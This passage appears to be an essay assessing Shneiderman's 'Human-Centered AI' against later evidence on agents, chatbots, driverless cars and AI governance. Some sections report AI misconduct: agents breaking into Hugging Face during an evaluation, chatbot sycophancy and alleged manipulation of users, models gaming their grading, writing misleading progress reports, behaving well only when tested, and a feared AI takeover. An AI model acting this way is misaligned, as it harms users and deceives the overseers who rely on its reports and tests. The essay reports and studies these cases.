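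Andrada, a philosopher, questions whether doing more with a machine always extends a person's abilities, since people sometimes lose an ability they hand over. She cites growing evidence that GPS devices are not always good for people's ability to navigate. This is a problem for Shneiderman because route selection in navigation apps is one of his supertools. Andrada agrees with him that good controls are crucial for extending people's abilities, but a driver who never overrides the suggested route gets no practice at finding the way, even if the app allows it.

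Her second criticism is that Shneiderman lists protecting the environment among the aims of human-centered AI without considering AI's ecological footprint. He says almost nothing about hardware. She also doubts that everyone values self-efficacy and autonomy as he does, since some cultures may give as much weight to sustainability or to care for other forms of life. *Making Sense of the Human in Human-Centered AI*, which draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, finds a similar pattern across prominent writing on the subject, with features that include universalism and individualism.

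Shneiderman could say that control is useful whatever people value. For example, someone who cares about energy use can turn down a smart thermostat. That argument works for choices that one person can make, but control of this kind doesn't help a community decide whether it wants the technology at all.

The harshest review appeared in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society. The reviewer notes that Shneiderman expects cars to need less driver control over time and more supervision from regional centers, and that he suggests letting police, fire and ambulance crews take control of nearby cars. The human in control would then often be someone other than the driver. The pain pump raised the same difficulty, but a patient and a nurse usually want the same thing, while a driver and a police officer may not.

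The reviewer is also scathing about Shneiderman's proposal that each development team appoint a "bias testing leader", and asks who would check that person's fairness. Shneiderman's governance plan assigns such checks to review boards, outside auditors and regulators, which the reviewer dismisses as layers of bureaucracy. The two objections are hard to reconcile, because anyone who checks the bias testing leader adds a layer.

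The criticism of Shneiderman's remarks on China is stronger. He acknowledges that some people consider China's camera network and Social Credit System invasive, but then describes the data they supply as an advantage for AI research. Since the book argues for keeping people in control of AI, it should have said more about governments that use the technology to control them.

### Scores, staff and influence on policy

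In Business Ethics Quarterly, Killoran and Park praise how Shneiderman connects values with sound engineering, but they doubt his scale for trustworthiness. They fear that developers could use it as superficial cover for the laboratory-led approach he opposes. They think trustworthiness, dignity and justice have no common measure, and would rather give companies incentives to test AI before releasing it and to keep people in control. Their fear is reasonable, but whoever provides the incentives must be able to tell good testing from bad, so their alternative also needs some kind of measurement.

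Taylor, writing for the policy readers of Issues in Science and Technology, raises concerns about the cost of human-centered AI, which requires software engineers, designers, policymakers and business leaders, and time to build relationships among them. Not every organisation has these people or the time. Shneiderman would reply that useless products are expensive too, and he doesn't expect any industry to adopt all of his recommendations. Even so, large companies could afford much more of the plan than small ones. Taylor also wanted more advice on involving users beyond interviewing them, for example through storyboards.

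In ZDNET's *Human-Centered AI, book review*, the technology journalist Wendy Grossman liked the book's attention to corporate power. She says few other books on AI discuss how to press the owners of these systems towards social fairness. She suspects people now worry less about losing their jobs to robots than about machines deciding their benefits, mortgages or pay. If she is right, Part 4 matters more than the design advice, because the people affected by such decisions often don't use the software themselves. Shneiderman offers these people few controls, one of which is a set of sliders for mortgage applicants.

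Marc Steen reviewed the book for the journal Prometheus. The book's publisher, Oxford University Press, quotes him as saying that it "does a great job in promoting HCAI" and discusses several very practical ideas. Because the publisher chose the quotation, it would not include any reservations he had.

Direct use of the book by governments or standards bodies is hard to trace, but the rival view's influence is easier to see in the United States. Xu and Gao point out that the government's 2023 plan for AI research calls for more work on human-AI teaming. Endsley also wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology while it was drafting its framework for managing AI risks, urging it to draw on the National Academies report. Her letter doesn't show that the institute accepted the argument.

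### A popular term with no agreed meaning

The spread of the phrase "human-centered AI" is poor evidence of Shneiderman's influence, because others used similar language before him. Stanford University opened an institute with that name in 2019. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) quotes a European Union document from the same year on the "human-centric approach to AI". Xu and Gao say they originally proposed human-centered AI in 2019 as an approach combining people, technology and ethics.

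Shneiderman's influence is clearer in Xu's 2026 chapter, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*. Xu adopts his aim of amplifying and empowering people, and calls his side's worries about AI teammates valid. But Xu describes AI as "tool + collaborator", and says that its output is probabilistic and depends on context, while older software is predictable. That is a problem for Shneiderman's argument that people should take responsibility for their tools because they can predict what the tools will do.

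Practitioners don't clearly put control first either. In *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, Pyae (2025) collected 81 definitions of human-centered AI and, with the help of 15 experts, reduced them to 26 attributes. He then asked 120 AI professionals and other experts to rate each attribute's importance from 1 to 7. "Human values" had the highest average rating, 5.91. "Human control" averaged 5.38, which placed it last in the second of four tiers, and its ratings varied more than those of any other attribute in the top two tiers.

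The gap between the two is only about half a point, and "human values" covers fairness, transparency and privacy, which few people would rate low. Two of the attributes, "human-centric design" and "human-centered design principles", do little to define human-centeredness because they repeat the term. The survey is better evidence that practitioners disagree about control than that they consider it unimportant.

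Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, challenges the term "human-centered AI" in an April 2026 paper in Behavioral Sciences that mentions Shneiderman's book only in passing. She defines AI as a relationship in which a device appears to do some of people's mental work. By this definition, even an abacus can qualify as AI, and all AI already involves people, including the low-paid workers who help train and correct chatbots. She thinks the term hides this human involvement.

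Shneiderman, however, means that AI should serve people, and a system can involve many people without serving them. Guest's more useful point is that AI should also serve the workers behind it, whereas Shneiderman's design advice is mostly about users.

Guest also asks whether a device enhances a mental ability, replaces it harmlessly or displaces it and leaves people less skilled. Like Shneiderman, she approves of the camera. She classes image generators, companion chatbots and language models used for essays as harmful displacement in every case. That seems too sweeping by her own method, because she says a calculator harms a child who hasn't learned to add but not an adult who has. An experienced writer using a language model may be more like that adult. Guest would reply that a chatbot's answer is often harder to specify and check than a calculator's.

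## After generative AI: the book's claims against the evidence to December 2026

The paperback of *Human-Centered AI* came out in July 2025. Oxford University Press lists 27 chapters and a personal epilogue, with no new chapter or preface, so the book's argument still predates ChatGPT. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and made generative AI (models that produce text, images or code on request) familiar to the public. Shneiderman has responded to chatbots and AI agents elsewhere, mostly in a weekly newsletter that had more than 3,000 subscribers by 2023.

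### Shneiderman on chatbots, agents and existential risk

Shneiderman called ChatGPT impressive "as a supertool" in *On the occasion of the 100th Note on "Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence"* (2023). He also wanted stronger protection against its fabrications and abusive language, and sided with those who would pause the spread of such systems but continue developing them. He had come to think that seeking safer systems was more realistic than promising fully safe ones.

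Shneiderman dislikes chatbots that say "I". FlowingData quotes a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill in which he calls the desire to make machines seem human a "zombie idea". When ChatGPT apologised in 2023 for not being able to help with a request, he suggested it should say instead that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. This wording tells the user who is responsible. It works well for a rule the company chose. It works less well for a fabricated fact, because nobody at OpenAI designed the fabrication, though the company is still answerable for the product.

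Shneiderman (2026), in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, also rejects the word "agent", because he thinks it makes computers sound human when only people have intentions. He would let users begin with a request in ordinary language and then refine it with buttons, menus and sliders. ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about, and his proposed panel would display some of the available goals, styles, tones and formats. He bases the idea on booking sites for restaurants, flights and hotels. Those sites are easier to design, because their designers know in advance what a customer has to specify.

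Chirag Shah, who studies how people look for information, objected that "just a tool" may understate what is at stake. A hammer doesn't change what people believe they know or weaken their motivation to learn. Shah also proposed a competition to build a search interface that is measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window. That would be a fair test of the control panel, which Shneiderman has so far supported only with examples and his own belief that it would help.

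Existential risk is not among the main topics in Shneiderman's 2023 review of his first 100 newsletters. He came closest to it when he praised *How AI Fails Us*, a paper that calls artificial general intelligence "poorly defined" and criticises AI designed for autonomy and competition with people. The dangers mentioned in Maryland Today's *Op/ed*, a summary of his September 2022 opinion article, are political tyranny and threats to privacy, both of which people might bring about with AI.

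### Do tools serve people better than agents?

An AI agent, in current usage, is a generative model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Pattie Maes, Shneiderman's opponent in the 1997 debate, had said in 1995 that people would not be able to live without agents. Events have favoured Maes on what agents can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

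This is a problem for Shneiderman's formula for using a supertool, in which a person previews and starts each action. Previewing three working days of programming step by step would use up most of the time saved. Instead, the user sets a goal and inspects the result, much as NASA's operators do with a Mars rover. If Shneiderman counts this as using a supertool, he and Maes disagree mainly about what to call it; otherwise, agents do valuable work that his preferred design cannot.

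METR's figure is limited evidence against Shneiderman's argument. It measures the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, using tasks whose answers can be checked. In work without such a check, the user has to notice the failures. The figure also measures only what a model can do, not whether people get better results by delegating a job or by doing it themselves with a powerful tool.

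The case for human control has become stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Microsoft has since drafted a code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above autonomy and finishing a task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is evidence only of what the company intends.

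A control panel is of little use to someone who can't follow what is happening. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents impedes oversight, and that long use of AI erodes the mental skills it requires. Companies tell users to check the output but give them almost no means of doing it well. This is a position paper, not an experiment. It extends Andrada's worry about lost skills to the skill of supervising.

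Keeping track of AI agents gets harder as their number grows. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents* predicts that people will struggle to follow many agents working on the same code. *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, identifies human understanding as the new bottleneck and adopts the kind of remedy Shneiderman proposed.

Some of Shneiderman's older advice transfers easily. Cohoon (2026), writing for Berkeley Lab, takes a 1990 usability rule that systems should have clearly marked exits and applies it to stop buttons for agents and version control for code. Version control lets a programmer restore what an agent has broken, but a sent email or a purchased plane ticket may be impossible to undo, so it makes sense to insist on a preview of such actions. Reversibility seems a better guide to how much to delegate than whether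 the software is called a tool or an agent.

Maes has moved a little towards Shneiderman's position. She told Rogers, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, that she is still optimistic about agents, but that "extremely naive" engineers spend too little time on how people interact with them.

### Does imitating people mislead designers?

Shneiderman's examples of failed attempts to imitate humans were mostly robots such as Asimo. Chatbots have been far more successful. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that human-like products disappoint the people who try them.

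But ChatGPT could owe most of its popularity to accepting requests in ordinary language, rather than to presenting itself as someone who apologises and says "I". Shneiderman's criticism of Clifford Nass applies here too, since the success of one design doesn't show that another would have done worse. *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbots give users only an illusion of high agency, and calls for more systems that don't rely on conversation.

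The harms are serious, although it is often unclear how much human-like design contributed to them. Lawsuits allege that ChatGPT manipulated users emotionally and encouraged suicide. In his March 2026 newsletter, Shneiderman quotes researchers at Data & Society on how American states have responded. California and New York require companion chatbots to tell users that they are not human and to refer suicidal users to crisis lines, while Illinois bans chatbots designed to provide therapy.

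He also cites an article in Science by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. People who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair a relationship. They also rated those answers as higher in quality. This is good evidence that users' approval is a poor measure of what is good for them, which weakens the argument from ChatGPT's popularity. It is weaker evidence against human-like design, because a chatbot can give sycophantic answers without calling itself "I".

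Lionel Robert, whom Shneiderman cites in the book against robot teammates, suggests a different explanation for human-like chatbots. "Dependence is problematic," he says in Hindi (2025), in *Robert*, but "it's good for business." If he is right, designers may be building these chatbots because they are profitable, not because they are misled, and a better theory of design would not stop them. Laws and liability might, which is one reason to care about language that hides who is responsible. As Brookings points out, responsibility looks more ambiguous when we say a system "decided" something than when we say a company configured, tested and released it.

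### Do people with AI perform best?

The best evidence on this claim is mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between groups in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
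| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks of deciding | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

AI clearly helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People seem to add most when they are good enough at the task to know when to overrule the AI.

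*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* describes human-AI teams as showing positive synergy in creating content, but the pooled estimate is less certain because its margin of error includes zero and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. The experiments also predate today's models. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more tasks may fall into the table's last row, where letting a person make the final decision lowers performance. There may still be good reasons to let the person decide, such as accountability, but Shneiderman promised that control and performance would go together.

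A medical trial gave a more encouraging result. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) reported on a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, AI software sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas for radiologists. In the other, two radiologists read each scan without AI. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

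This large test of a real service supports Shneiderman's view that AI can make experts better at their work. It can't show whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone, because no group had its scans read only by software.

Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, share Shneiderman's preference for augmenting workers and argue that computer science leans towards automation partly for economic reasons and partly because of its own culture. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, but unemployment was 4.0%, far from the mass unemployment Shneiderman argued against (HRD America, December 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). However, Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies attributed to AI (Fortune, December 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

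### Were self-driving cars oversold?

In February 2020 Shneiderman wrote that cars in which passengers could read or sleep might be "an overstatement of what is possible in the next decade". His chart placed the self-driving cars of 2020 as high in automation but lacking in human control, and he said they could become reliable, safe and trustworthy by 2040. Later that year he endorsed a New York Times profile that, according to the University of Maryland's *Shneiderman's human-computer interaction advocacy profiled in The New York Times*, described him as believing that fully automated cars were misguided.

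Eight months after the paper, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area. By April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities, and its passengers can read or sleep. For these rides the warning was too pessimistic. The warning holds up better for a private car that can go anywhere, because Waymo chooses and maps the areas it serves.

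The safety data are also better than Shneiderman's caution would suggest. Researchers at Waymo (Kusano et al., 2025) compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The company has an obvious interest in the result, and the distance is too short to say much about deaths alone, since American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

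Shneiderman's ideas fit remote assistance best. As Waymo described it in 2024, when a car meets a confusing situation, such as an unusual road closure, its software can send a request for advice to a remote worker. The software still drives and can reject the advice. This resembles Shneiderman's control center but gives people much less control than he wanted by 2040. The passenger has almost no control, and the remote worker mostly advises rather than commands. Remote assistance also partly answers Baecker's worry about people who have no time to step in, because the software handles emergencies and people help with confusing situations.

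Driverless cars have had serious failures too. In October 2023 a car run by Waymo's competitor Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The car had followed a rule to leave the traffic lane after a crash, which is usually sensible but was dangerous here. Shneiderman had such unusual cases in mind when he asked for human control.

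### Can AI borrow its oversight from other industries?

Parts of Shneiderman's governance plan are now close to official policy, though still mostly as promises. The White House said on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may have to start without the kind of existing rules that accounting firms use to check a company's books.

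Shneiderman himself identifies a deeper difference from accounting in the University of Maryland's *Accountants to the AI rescue* (2023), where he says that large language models cannot be audited directly because even their designers don't fully understand how they work. An auditor can still examine test results, incident records and managers' decisions. That would show whether a company was careful, which is useful, but even a careful company can release a model that behaves in ways it didn't expect.

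Incident reporting has gone further, because the law now requires some of it. In September 2025, California passed a statute that requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Shneiderman's model was NASA's aviation reporting system, to which pilots and controllers send confidential accounts of small mistakes and near misses. That system is valuable because it receives so many reports. California's law covers only critical incidents, so it will produce far fewer cases to learn from.

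Insurers have moved both towards and away from the role Shneiderman proposed for them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, which let insurers avoid the risk instead of setting conditions for covering it. But a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in 2025 to combine insurance for AI agents with safety standards and audits, which is very close to Shneiderman's proposal. Neither development yet shows that insurance makes AI safer.

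The European Union's AI Act is the closest legal equivalent to his plan. It requires automatic logs, human oversight and risk management for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The delay doesn't refute Shneiderman, who warned that wide adoption would take decades, but it means nobody can yet say whether the borrowed methods work for AI as they did for aircraft.

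### What training rewards

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks the main danger lies in how models are trained, which Shneiderman's design advice hardly addresses. Forbes Australia reports in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) that he told an audience in Toronto he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

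The sycophancy research shows how this can happen on a small scale. If people rate flattering answers highly and a company trains its model on those ratings, the model learns to flatter. A slider that lets the user choose a blunter tone may change the wording without removing the learned tendency to flatter. The same problem affects the displays and completion reports that Shneiderman recommends. If a model writes its own progress reports and its training rewarded reports that looked good, those reports could be easy to read but mislead the supervisor about the work.

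Shneiderman's governance plan holds up better against this objection than his interfaces do. Separate software can record what an agent does, so the audit trail doesn't depend on the agent's own account, and outsiders can test a model before its release. He could also say that choosing what to reward is a design decision for which the developer is responsible. He would be right, but that wouldn't show the developer how to write a reward that a capable model can't game. Testing is also limited, because a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test.

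Christiano's three-year timeline is a forecast, and many people who share the worry would give a longer period or a lower probability. But the objection doesn't depend on the date, because it applies to any system capable enough to mislead the people who grade it, even one with an excellent control panel.
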